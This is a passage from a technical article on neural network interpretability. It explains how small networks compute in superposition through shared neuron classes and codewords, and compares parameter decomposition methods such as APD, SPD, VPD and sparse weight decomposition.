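A neuron's class depends on the pair being considered. A neuron with 75 high weights and 25 low ones belongs to class A for 2,775 pairs, to one of the B classes for 1,875 and to class C for 300. It raises the outputs for the pairs where it is in class A or C and lowers the rest. This pattern does not give the neuron a useful role description, but four classes and one formula account for all 4,950 outputs.

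### Noise from the other inputs

When three inputs are on, at least one lies outside any given pair, and that input shifts each neuron's sum by 0.1 or −0.25, depending on the neuron's weight. These shifts are about as large as the differences in the table, so no single neuron gives a reliable answer.

The class averages are much more reliable. Classes A and B1 differ only in their weight on $v_2$, so when $v_2$ is off, their average activities should be equal whatever the other inputs are. The same is true of B2 and C. The errors therefore cancel on average whenever either input is off. When both are on, together with one other input, about 75% of the neurons in class A have an activity of 0.35, and the rest of class A and all neurons in the other three classes are off. The formula then gives 1.05, which a multiplier slightly below 4 would correct.

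Some random variation remains because each class is a finite sample of neurons. With the weights above, three active inputs and 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the answer is about 0.12 when both inputs of the pair are off, 0.06 when one is on and 0.03 when both are on. Four times as many neurons would halve these figures.

More active inputs increase the noise because they add variation to each neuron's sum and blur the bend in the ReLU that separates the classes, and this blurring means the readout needs larger weights. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows in proportion to $s^2/d$, where $s$ is the number of active inputs and $d$ the number of neurons. The derivation uses several approximations, which Newgas acknowledges are not rigorously proved.

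A circuit search would do badly on this network. Removing any one neuron changes each output by at most about 0.02, and a random half of the neurons, with the readout rescaled, would compute the same functions with about 1.4 times the noise. As with the 100 equal neurons, the circuit found would depend mostly on the search's settings.

### Sparse and random designs

Hänni and colleagues designed such a network, with sparse connections, before anyone had trained one. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on a small random set of inputs, a weight of 0 on the others and a bias of −1, so it is on only if at least two of its inputs are on. The readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both inputs. If each connection exists with probability 0.1, a layer of 1,000 neurons has about ten such neurons for each pair. Those ten would be a reasonable circuit for that AND, even though each is also used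 for many other pairs.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the width of such a layer has to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as the square root of their number. In a deep network, small errors in one layer would grow in the next, so Hänni and colleagues put layers that correct errors between the layers that compute.

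Newgas suggests two reasons why training produced the dense design instead. The first is that the dense readout averages over hundreds of neurons for each pair, which more than offsets the extra noise in each neuron when few inputs are active. In the variance estimates, the dense design performs better as long as $s$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d/\log^2 m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. The second is that weight decay penalises a few large weights more than many small ones.

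The comparison is of little use for a layer of 1,000 neurons, however, because the theory concerns much larger layers. Hänni and colleagues set the probability of a connection at $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$. For $m = 100$ inputs and $d = 1{,}000$ neurons, this is 0.67 with natural logarithms, so even their "sparse" design would have about two thirds of the possible connections.

Another of their results is closer to what Newgas found. They proved that a linear readout can almost always recover the AND of every pair of inputs from a sufficiently wide layer of completely random weights. Their readout adds the neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. This is $A+C-B1-B2$ again, with any positive weight in place of 0.1 and any negative one in place of −0.25. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the rest,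 the readout had a similar pattern. Using two fixed values instead of random ones lowered the loss only by a constant factor. Most of the computation therefore comes from having many different neurons and a suitable readout, and training the first layer only refines it.

The same neurons can also compute other functions. For example, $\frac{20}{3}(B1+B2)-\frac{40}{3}C$ gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. A linear readout like this would also work on a random layer, so its success is weak evidence that a network uses the function. Hänni and colleagues extend this warning to features that sparse autoencoders find.

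Real networks probably benefit from sharing neurons in some such way. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found that computing functions takes far more neurons than storing features. According to Newgas, storing $m'$ features can take as few as about $\log m'$ neurons, whereas Adler and Shavit's method for computing $m'$ pairwise ANDs takes about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$. The number of neurons may therefore limit what a network can compute long before it limits how many features the network can store.

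### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

The second network has a simpler task but a more complicated history. Braun and colleagues built it in 2025 to test methods that split a network's weights into components. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to compute the ReLU of each one using only 50 neurons. A naive solution would use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the rest. An ignored input costs an average squared error of

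$$\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx=\tfrac16,$$

so the naive loss is half of that, 0.0833 per input. The trained network did better, and it handled all 100 inputs about equally well, which looked like computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the network's design. The network first turns its 100 inputs into 1,000 numbers by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix $E$. The 50 neurons add their output to these numbers, as in a residual stream, and $E^\top$ then converts the total back into 100 outputs. If the columns of $E$ were exactly perpendicular, $E^\top E$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and the inputs would come back unchanged. Random columns are only nearly perpendicular, so what comes back is $(I-M)x$, where $M$ is a matrix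 of small numbers. The network's target was $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which left the neurons to supply

$$x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-(I-M)x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx.$$

The term $Mx$ mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the network without the random matrix, so that they could set $M$ directly:

- With $M=0$, the trained network did no better than the naive loss on sparse inputs.
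- With a random $M$, the advantage returned. It increased with the size of $M$ up to a point and then declined.
- When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level.

The last test rules out the possibility that mixing merely helps training to find a solution that would also work without it.

Sharing couldn't have helped, because no arrangement of 50 neurons can beat the naive solution when inputs come one at a time and the loss is the squared error. If we set each input to 1 in turn, with the others off, and write the outputs as the columns of a 100 × 100 matrix, a perfect network would produce the identity matrix. But the outputs are all computed from 50 neurons, so the matrix has rank 50 at most, and the total squared error of such a matrix is at least 50. The naive solution, which gets 50 columns right and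 leaves the other 50 at zero, already has an error of 50.

Mixing changes the target matrix for positive inputs to $I+M$, which is stronger in some directions than in others. The network can then reproduce the 50 strongest directions and lose less on the weaker ones. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues found from the weights that the neurons' directions lay mostly among the 50 strongest. Their explanation is incomplete, however, because weights they constructed from $M$ alone beat the naive loss but did not match the trained network.

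### Making the neurons share

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing. They also changed the loss from the square of each error to its fourth power, which penalises one large error much more heavily than many small ones.

The effect of this change can be estimated. If 50 neurons carry 100 inputs, each input leaks into the others' outputs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the smallest possible average squared leak when a linear readout returns each of $F$ features at full strength from $d$ dimensions:

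$$\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

For 100 features and 50 dimensions this is $1/99$, so about 0.1 leaks into each of the other outputs. Suppose the leaks are as small and as even as possible, and the network scales all its outputs by a factor $g$. For a single active input with the value 1, the sum of the squared errors is $(1-g)^2+g^2$, and the sum of the fourth powers of the errors is $(1-g)^4+g^4/99$.

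| Solution | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: 50 inputs exact, 50 ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared, outputs scaled by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Shared, outputs scaled by 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.0056 |

Sharing can only equal the naive solution when errors are squared, but it is far better when they are raised to the fourth power, and the best scale is then 0.82. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a scale of about 0.81 in their trained network. This agreement is closer than expected from such a simple calculation, since two inputs are active on average and real leaks are uneven, but it supports their view that the network shrinks its outputs to limit the leaks.

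The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times that of the trained network. Training with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 or 8 instead of 4 also spread the error evenly over the inputs, while training with the ordinary squared loss produced the naive solution.

Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on which errors matter. Newgas's weighting of the three cases probably had a similar effect to raising errors to the fourth power, because it made small errors on the thousands of inactive pairs count for less.

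### Codewords

The trained weights again fall into two groups. Each input has a large positive weight, about 0.34, on five to seven neurons and a small negative one, about −0.02, on all the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the neurons with large weights the input's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

In a smaller example of such a code, four neurons serve six inputs, and each input connects to a different pair of neurons with weights of 1. If only the input that uses neurons 1 and 2 is active, with a value of 1, the hidden activity is $(1,1,0,0)$. The pseudoinverse of the incoming weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them, can read this out. It returns 0.67 for the active input, 0.17 for each of the four inputs that share one neuron with it, and −0.33 for the input that uses neurons 3 and 4. Multiplying the outputs by a constant can bring the 0.67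 closer to 1, but it also moves the other five outputs further from 0. If the active input is negative, all four neurons stay off and every output is 0, as a ReLU requires.

The trained network's readout is very close to a scaled pseudoinverse, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the readout with a scaled pseudoinverse, the loss rose by only 15%.

To test whether a codeword identifies its input, they also took the hidden activity values that one input produced and moved them onto the neurons of another input's codeword. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output was then the one for the new codeword. Which output responds therefore depends on which neurons are active rather than on their exact values.

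Next, they replaced the network's weights with a formula. Let $C$ be a table with a 1 wherever a neuron belongs to an input's codeword and a 0 elsewhere. The incoming and outgoing weights are then

$$W=aC+b(1-C),\qquad A=c\,W^{+},$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. The formula has three free numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the readout. With the trained network's codewords, it gives a loss 1.13 times that of the original.

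This description consists of three numbers and a long list of codewords, but the list can be replaced. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried the same formula with five-neuron codewords that they generated themselves. For some of these codes, they repeatedly swapped neurons between codewords to reduce the overlaps.

| Codewords used in the formula | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
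| The trained network's own | 1.13 |
| Equal use of all neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Equal use of all neurons, overlaps not reduced | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps not reduced | 1.90 |

The best artificial code does as well as the trained one, so we can replace the list of codewords with a rule that each input gets five neurons, all neurons are used equally often and the overlaps are small. We can describe what neuron 23 does only by naming the ten or so inputs that happen to use it, and a different assignment would have worked just as well. The explanation describes a population of neurons, as the integral did for modular addition, and most facts about individual neurons are accidents of training.

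Even so, the output for one input depends mainly on five to seven neurons, which a circuit search could find. The network as a whole has no small circuit, because every neuron is needed for something. Newgas's network is a harder case because even a single output depends on the whole layer.

Some of the trained network's performance remains unexplained. Its weights inside the codewords vary, and making them all equal harms performance. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variance in those weights. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted individual weights to a code that used all neurons equally, the weights varied almost as much. Fitting the trained codewords' weights individually lowers the relative loss from 1.13 to 1.05, and keeping the three-number encoder while training the readout freely lowers it to 1.06. Only the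 full trained network, which has both individual weights and a freely trained readout, reaches 1.00.

### A network that works like a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, found similar codes in a network with a different task. The network receives a weighted mixture of a few tokens from a large vocabulary. It has to give each of those tokens the same probability, whatever its weight, and the other tokens almost none. The network has fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

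A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items are in a set. Each possible item has a few fixed positions in a row of bits, and adding an item sets its bits to 1. The computer tests whether an item is in the set by checking whether all its bits are 1. This test never misses an item that is in the set, but it can wrongly report one that isn't if other items have together set all of its bits.

In Gibson's network, each token has a fixed, random-looking set of positions with positive weights. The hidden layer evens out the positions where several tokens overlap, leaving an approximate record of which positions are in use. The readout uses exactly the same sets of positions as the incoming weights, and favours tokens whose positions are all in use.

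The network's errors are the most convincing evidence for this explanation, because predicting mistakes is more persuasive than predicting only successes. In the false positive that Gibson examined in detail, the network gave an absent token about the same probability as the real tokens, whose positions covered all of the absent token's positions. Tokens with all but one position covered received much smaller probabilities, similar to one another. But Gibson calls the explanation incomplete because it doesn't explain why the real tokens' probabilities are so nearly equal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that almost the same details remain unexplained in both networks, including the variation in the weights.

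### How much depends on sparse inputs

All these networks rely on few inputs being active at once. In the four-neuron example, suppose the input using neurons 1 and 2 and the input using neurons 3 and 4 are both 1. All four neurons are then equally active, every output is 0.33, and no readout could recover which two inputs were on.

Larger codes fail more gradually as more inputs become active. Suppose a layer has 50 neurons, and each of 100 inputs has a random codeword of five neurons. When two inputs are active, the chance that their codewords together cover the whole codeword of some inactive input is only about 1%. The expected number of inactive inputs covered is 0.8 when five inputs are active and about 10 when ten are active, which is as many as the active inputs themselves.

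Borobia and colleagues measured this limit in networks of different widths with twice as many features as neurons. For each network, they calculated how many features could be on together before a linear readout with a threshold could no longer be guaranteed to detect every feature. On average, all features remained readable as long as the number of active ones stayed below these limits:

| Neurons | Trained, fourth-power loss | Untrained, random weights | Trained, squared loss |
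|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

These limits are for the worst case, and most combinations of features would cause no trouble well beyond them. The results also confirm, on a separate task, that the fourth-power loss leads to sharing and the squared loss does not. But random weights account for most of the limit here too. Training adds between one and two features, and its relative advantage shrinks from 42% with 50 neurons to 18% with 400. Borobia and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a real ceiling, because they trained every network for the same number of steps, which may have been too few for the largest.

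In Newgas's experiments, the circuit with four classes began to break down when about ten of the 100 inputs were active, particularly in layers with no more neurons than inputs. Some networks then output about $0.4(v_1+v_2)$, which is 0.4 when one input is on and 0.8 when both are. With 50 active inputs and 100 neurons, class C had disappeared.

Nobody knows how sparse the features of large networks are. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction are sparse, and suggest that real networks may partly use dense features, which their theory doesn't cover. Their theory also covers only features that are either on or off, although the codewords found by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that something similar can work for continuous values.

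### How much depends on knowing the task

Each of these analyses began with a complete list of the inputs and the correct outputs. Newgas sorted neurons by their weights on two inputs because the task was about pairs. Someone who had only the weights would notice that the weights take two values, but couldn't tell from the first layer alone which functions the network computes. The same neurons support AND, XOR and any other function of two inputs, and the readout determines which of these the network computes. In a larger network, the readout would be the next layer, with its own shared neurons.

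The codewords are also easy to miss in an unfamiliar basis. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their experiment with the random matrix that Braun and colleagues had used to spread the inputs over 1,000 dimensions. Training produced essentially the same solution, with codewords of five to seven neurons, and a three-number description of it had 1.13 times the trained loss. But they could see the codewords only after multiplying the weights by that matrix, which they had chosen themselves. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the feature directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and any mistakes would make the two groups of weights harder to tell apart.

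Neuron classes are also useful only if the layer is wide enough for each class to have many members, so that its noise averages out. ARC's network for finding the second-largest number has 16 neurons, and every number in the sequence matters to the answer. In a 16-neuron layer with Newgas's weights, class C would contain one neuron on average, and the error in the AND of two inactive inputs would have a standard deviation of about 0.9, nearly as large as the difference between true and false outputs.

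## Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits a network's trained weights into several sets of weights that sum to the original, whereas neuron classes and codewords explain a layer by grouping its neurons. These sets, called parameter components, are chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A component can contain weights from any number of neurons and layers, so the approach does not depend on specialised neurons.

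The three-neuron copier gives a small example. Its matrix of incoming weights is the sum of three matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\2&1&-2\\2&-2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\2&0&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&1&0\\0&-2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&-2\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When only $a$ is nonzero, the last two matrices multiply zeros, so deleting them has no effect. Each matrix has one role, carrying one input into the hidden layer, but it uses all three neurons, and none of them has a role of its own.

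Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, expect the same of larger networks. Suppose a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and several layers. They contend that a single component holds this fact. Deleting that component should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

### Attribution-based decomposition

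There are countless ways to write a matrix as a sum. Braun and colleagues look for the one that gives the shortest description, in bits, of what the network does on each input. This leads them to three aims. The components should add up to the trained weights (faithfulness), each input should need few of them (minimality), and each one should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), minimises a loss with one term for each aim:

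$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\|^2+\beta\,D\Big(f(x;\theta),\,f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c\in S(x)}P_c\big)\Big)+\alpha\sum_{c\in S(x)}\sum_m\lambda_{c,m}^{\,p}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $P_c$ is a component of the same length, and $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output on input $x$. The set $S(x)$ contains the components selected for that input, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs.

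Faithfulness in the first term applies to the weights themselves. This is stricter than faithfulness for a circuit, which only has to reproduce behaviour, because many different weights can produce the same behaviour.

The second term runs the network with only the selected components and compares the result with the original output. To select them, APD estimates how much each component affects the $n$ outputs:

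$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{o=1}^{n}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}.$$

It keeps the $k$ components with the highest estimates, where the user chooses $k$. Like edge attribution patching, it uses a linear approximation of the network around its current state, so its estimates are inaccurate where that approximation is poor.

The third term limits the rank of the components. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction, and any matrix is a sum of such pieces. The singular values $\lambda_{c,m}$ are the sizes of these pieces. Raising them to a power $p$ below 1 favours components with few pieces.

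Two rank-one pieces belong in the same component if describing them together takes fewer bits. Suppose there are 128 components, so naming one takes 7 bits, and recording the strength of each piece takes 8. Two pieces that are always active together take $2\times(7+8)=30$ bits as separate components, but $7+2\times8=23$ bits as one component of rank two.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the correct components. One network, from *Toy Models of Superposition*, computes $\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. It compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then approximately reconstructs them. As in the copier, a column of $W$ matters only when its input is nonzero, so the components should be the five columns. APD found all five, which standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition can't do because they split a matrix with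 two rows into at most two components.

Braun and colleagues also decomposed the compressed computation network, which has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, and the component used the same neurons as the original network did for that function. They then deleted half of the components at a time. The output changed little if the components for the active inputs remained, and much more if any of them were deleted. However, some components also computed part of a second function.

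These results took a lot of tuning. With $k$ set to an average of 1.28 components per input, APD divided some functions between several components. With an average of 1, it more often put two functions into the same component. Splitting the 50 neurons over two layers produced more such errors. On a network with hand-written weights, small changes to the settings led to very different results. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the decomposition they show from many runs.

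### Random ablations

APD's components are also large, since each one is as big as the whole network. The decomposed part of the compressed computation network has 100,000 weights, and APD used 130 components, so together they contain 13 million numbers. Components this large would rule out using APD on language models.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A rank-one matrix with 50 rows and 1,000 columns can be stored as 1,050 numbers, so 100 subcomponents for each of two such matrices take 210,000. SPD can use more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, which lets it separate features in superposition. If a mechanism has a higher rank or spans several layers, someone has to group its subcomponents afterwards.

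SPD also drops the gradient estimates and the fixed $k$. For every subcomponent $c$ it trains a tiny network to predict a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, which states how much of the subcomponent the input $x$ needs. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m_c=g_c(x)+(1-g_c(x))\,r_c,\qquad r_c\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

If a subcomponent's importance is 1, the mask leaves it intact. At 0.95 the mask can remove up to 5% of it, and at 0 the mask can remove any amount. Training requires the network to give its original output under these random ablations, while a penalty on $\sum_c g_c(x)^p$ pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent should have a high importance only if removing part of it changes the output. Another loss term makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, as in APD.

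Random partial ablations rule out a kind of uninformative decomposition that Braun and colleagues had already described. One could train a separate specialist network for each task that the original can do, then add a final component equal to the original weights minus all the specialists. The components would add up exactly to the original weights, and one specialist would be enough for each input, but no component would reveal how the original works. However, keeping a specialist and half of the final component produces nonsense. SPD tries such combinations during training, so this decomposition gets a high loss.

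The table compares each method's components with the true columns of $W$. A similarity of 1 means the directions match perfectly, and a length ratio of 1 means the lengths match on average.

| Network | APD: similarity | APD: length ratio | SPD: similarity | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
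| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components were too small, probably because its simplicity penalty shrinks them while the other loss terms require them to be full size. SPD avoids this conflict by penalising the components' importances instead of their sizes.

The extra identity matrix sits in the hidden layer and passes every value through unchanged. It tests for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks the same computation into finer features. Sparse autoencoders are prone to this, as with the copier's lookup table, and a transcoder can do the same to a linear map. Parameter components have to add up to the weights, so a method can't simply add more of them. In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available and used two for the two-dimensional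 identity matrix, the fewest possible.

SPD's results depended on the random seed in networks that spread their computation over two or three layers. In the two-layer case, the components also gave neurons slightly too much influence, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why.

### A disputed ground truth

APD and SPD split the outgoing weights of the compressed computation network differently. Both methods split the incoming weights into one component for each of the 100 inputs. APD split the outgoing weights into about 100 components, which Braun and colleagues took to be correct. SPD split them into 50 subcomponents that were all active whichever input was on, so they were in effect a single component of rank 50 containing the whole outgoing matrix.

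Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a badly chosen $k$. They say they were originally unsure which answer to expect, so the outgoing weights aren't a test with a known solution. The network's purpose is also in doubt, because Bhagat and colleagues later traced its low loss to a side effect of its random input matrix.

There is good reason to expect SPD's answer, because the hidden layer has too few dimensions to keep the features apart. The incoming weights take input from 1,000 dimensions, where 100 inputs can have almost perpendicular directions, so a component can respond to one input and barely to the others. The outgoing weights take input from only 50 neurons. By Borobia and colleagues' formula, the squared leaks from an active feature add up, on average, to at least as much as the feature itself. A decomposition has to reproduce the network's output,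 including these leaks, so it can't leave out the components that carry them.

The result still depends on the strength of the importance penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues made it too strong, SPD also split the outgoing weights into roughly one subcomponent per input. The importances then fell well below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. When the penalty was too weak, one input activated many subcomponents of the incoming weights. This is a milder form of the problem with ACDC's threshold, because these signs help to identify a bad setting.

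### Chosen ablations

Random ablations can miss the combinations that do the most damage. Suppose a network has 200 subcomponents with an importance of zero on some input. Half of them each add 0.1 to the output and the other half each subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel. SPD's random masks disturb this cancellation only slightly, and the typical error is about 0.4. Removing all the negative subcomponents and keeping all the positive ones would change the output by 10, but random sampling would almost never try that combination.

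*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for such combinations. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. On each input, VPD uses gradient ascent to look for the most damaging masks that the importances allow, and it trains the decomposition to withstand them. It also uses random masks.

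VPD counts two subcomponents as necessary if removing both is harmless but removing either one alone is not. Single-neuron ablation has a similar problem with cancelling pairs of neurons, but a decomposition can avoid it for such pairs because its units need not be single neurons. If two neurons always have the same activity $h_1=h_2$ and opposite outgoing weights $u$ and $-u$, their joint contribution is $u(h_1-h_2)$. A single rank-one subcomponent can compute this contribution. Since $h_1-h_2$ is always zero, the decomposition can remove the whole pair on every input, whereas a search over neurons would keep both.

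VPD also changes what counts as simple. Two mechanisms that write to the same direction on different inputs can merge into one rank-one matrix, so limiting the rank doesn't separate them. VPD therefore penalises how often a subcomponent is active, and the penalty grows slightly faster than proportionally. One subcomponent used on 2% of inputs gets a larger penalty than two used on 1% each combined. Each layer also has a leftover matrix that makes the parts sum exactly to the original weights, and the network has to work whether or not this leftover is present.

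With these changes, the method worked on a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Earlier work had applied SPD to only a single layer of GPT-2 Small, without testing it against chosen ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that VPD needed fewer active units than transcoders for a given accuracy under the standard training objectives. VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' units and suffered less from feature splitting. Some subcomponents in attention layers spanned several heads, so a search over whole heads could not have isolated them. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

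This edit is an intervention, which counts for more than a plausible description, but it covers a tiny part of the model.

An independent comparison was less favourable. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used VPD to replace one matrix at a time in larger language models. Standard VPD did not reproduce the original models closely enough for them to compare its circuits with those of other methods, so they used a modified version that reconstructs the matrix's output rather than the whole model's. Since they were testing a rival method, they may not have tuned VPD as well as its developers would have, but the result suggests that VPD isn't yet easy to apply to a new model.

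### Sparse inputs instead of sparse neurons

Parameter decomposition assumes that each input needs few components, rather than that a task needs few neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* states the assumption that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and acknowledges that a network without this property could not be decomposed into separate working parts.

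The assumption can hold however dense the weights are. The following argument is simple arithmetic, not a published experimental result. Before the ReLU, a layer without biases computes

$$Wx=x_1w_1+x_2w_2+\dots+x_{100}w_{100},$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$. If three of the 100 inputs are nonzero, three columns determine the result exactly. With 1,000 neurons, as in Newgas's network, that is 3,000 of the 100,000 weights. All 1,000 neurons may still be needed, and no weight has to be zero.

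Now let all 100 inputs be independent Gaussian random numbers. None of them is ever exactly zero, so every column contributes to the sums every time. Some contributions are small, and one could try to keep only the largest. If the columns are perpendicular and equally long, the average share of the sums' squared size that remains is:

| Columns kept | 3 of 100 inputs nonzero | 100 Gaussian inputs |
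|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 19% |
| 45 | 100% | 90% |
| 75 | 100% | 99% |

Other rank-one pieces would not help. Independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance have the same distribution along every direction, so an input's component along any piece's input direction is almost never zero. If the inputs varied mainly along a few directions, a few pieces might be enough, but every input would use the same ones.

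When a ReLU neuron is off, its incoming weights can be removed, because shrinking a negative sum towards zero leaves the neuron off. If we split the matrix by rows, with one component per neuron, we would therefore need only the components for neurons that are on. This saves about half the components if sums are positive as often as negative. But the units would again be single neurons, and we can't describe their roles in a network without specialised neurons.

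The published results that bear on this argument fit it. In SPD's toy models the inputs were sparse, with an average of two active out of 40 in one network and one out of 100 in another. SPD split the matrices that read these inputs into one component per input. It did not split the two matrices that read a crowded hidden layer, which were the identity matrix and the outgoing weights of the compressed computation network. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one network, one on sparse inputs and one on Gaussian inputs, and see whether SPD or VPD can split the incoming weights of both.

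The argument also weakens the evidence from the toy models. For sparse inputs, the columns meet all the requirements of a good decomposition whatever the network does with them, even if the weights are random. Finding one component per input confirms that the method can recover a known structure but reveals little about what the network computes.

In class B1 of Newgas's network, $v_1$ raises a neuron's activity when $v_2$ is off but has no effect when $v_2$ is on, so the effects of the two columns aren't additive. The four neuron classes account for this interaction, which a list of active columns leaves out. The columns show which weights to study for a given input, but the nonlinear step still needs a separate explanation.

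Whether to look for few neurons or few components therefore depends on the data as well as the network. A language model probably doesn't use most of its stored facts to process any one sentence, which suits parameter decomposition. In ARC's task of finding the second-largest number in a sequence, every number matters, so a decomposition of the 16-neuron network could easily leave its matrices undivided.

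### Factoring a matrix into two sparse ones

Yan and colleagues look for sparsity in a different place. Their method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), replaces a dense matrix $W$ with a product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose entries are mostly zero. If $h$ is the activity that enters the layer, written as a row, then

$$hW\approx hAB=\sum_i (h\cdot a_i)\,b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is a column of $A$ and $b_i$ is a row of $B$. Each term is a rank-one unit, as in SPD, but it reads from only a few places and writes to only a few places. The connections are the same for every input, so SWD does not require an input to use few units.

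The fit minimises the average of $\|hW-hAB\|^2$ over a sample of the model's activity $h$, with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$. No known method finds the best solution efficiently, so SWD alternates between the two factors, improving one while holding the other fixed and setting entries to zero to stay within the limit. Using real activity makes the fit more accurate in the directions that matter most for the model. A second version uses only the weights and treats all directions equally.

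To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task and keep the highest-ranked ones. They then measure how well the model performs the task when they replace the other units with their averages, and how much performance drops when they replace the selected units instead. They tested GPT-2 Small and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they required the replacements to match in next-word loss to within 0.001.

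SWD reached the same accuracy as the transcoders and the modified VPD with less than 1% of their training data. Its circuits typically needed fewer connections for the same results on a task. Counting connections favours a method designed to use few of them, but Yan and colleagues also report fewer units. Exact factorisations with dense factors did not give the same advantage, so it seems to come from the sparse connections. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once, the errors accumulated, and they retrained the nonzero entries to compensate. As with transcoders, the resulting circuits are those of the replacement model rather than the original.

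SWD can find hidden structure in a fully dense matrix. For example, one 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix has 256 entries, all 1 or −1, and is exactly the product of two matrices with 64 nonzero entries each. Most dense matrices have no such structure. Two factors this sparse have only 128 adjustable numbers between them, which can match 256 arbitrary weights only by luck, so their product will usually be an approximation. Using a sample of activity can reduce the error if the activity is stronger in some directions than in others. For independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, it is equally strong in every direction, and the two versions of SWD become the same.

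A small network that needs all its weights may therefore lose accuracy under SWD, possibly enough to change what it computes. Yan and colleagues tested language models, whose much larger matrices may contain more redundancy. A quick test of how well the method works on small networks would be to factor a 16-neuron network's recurrent matrix at several sparsity levels and measure the network's error rate at each.

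## Training a sparse network in place of a dense one

The methods so far look for a better way to describe a network that is already trained. Another option is to train a new network under a constraint that keeps most of its weights at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The new network should be easier to explain, but it is a different network, and how much we can learn from it about a dense network depends on why that network is dense. Density could be an accident of training that another procedure would avoid, or an efficient way to do the task with the neurons available.

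### When training makes a network sparse by itself

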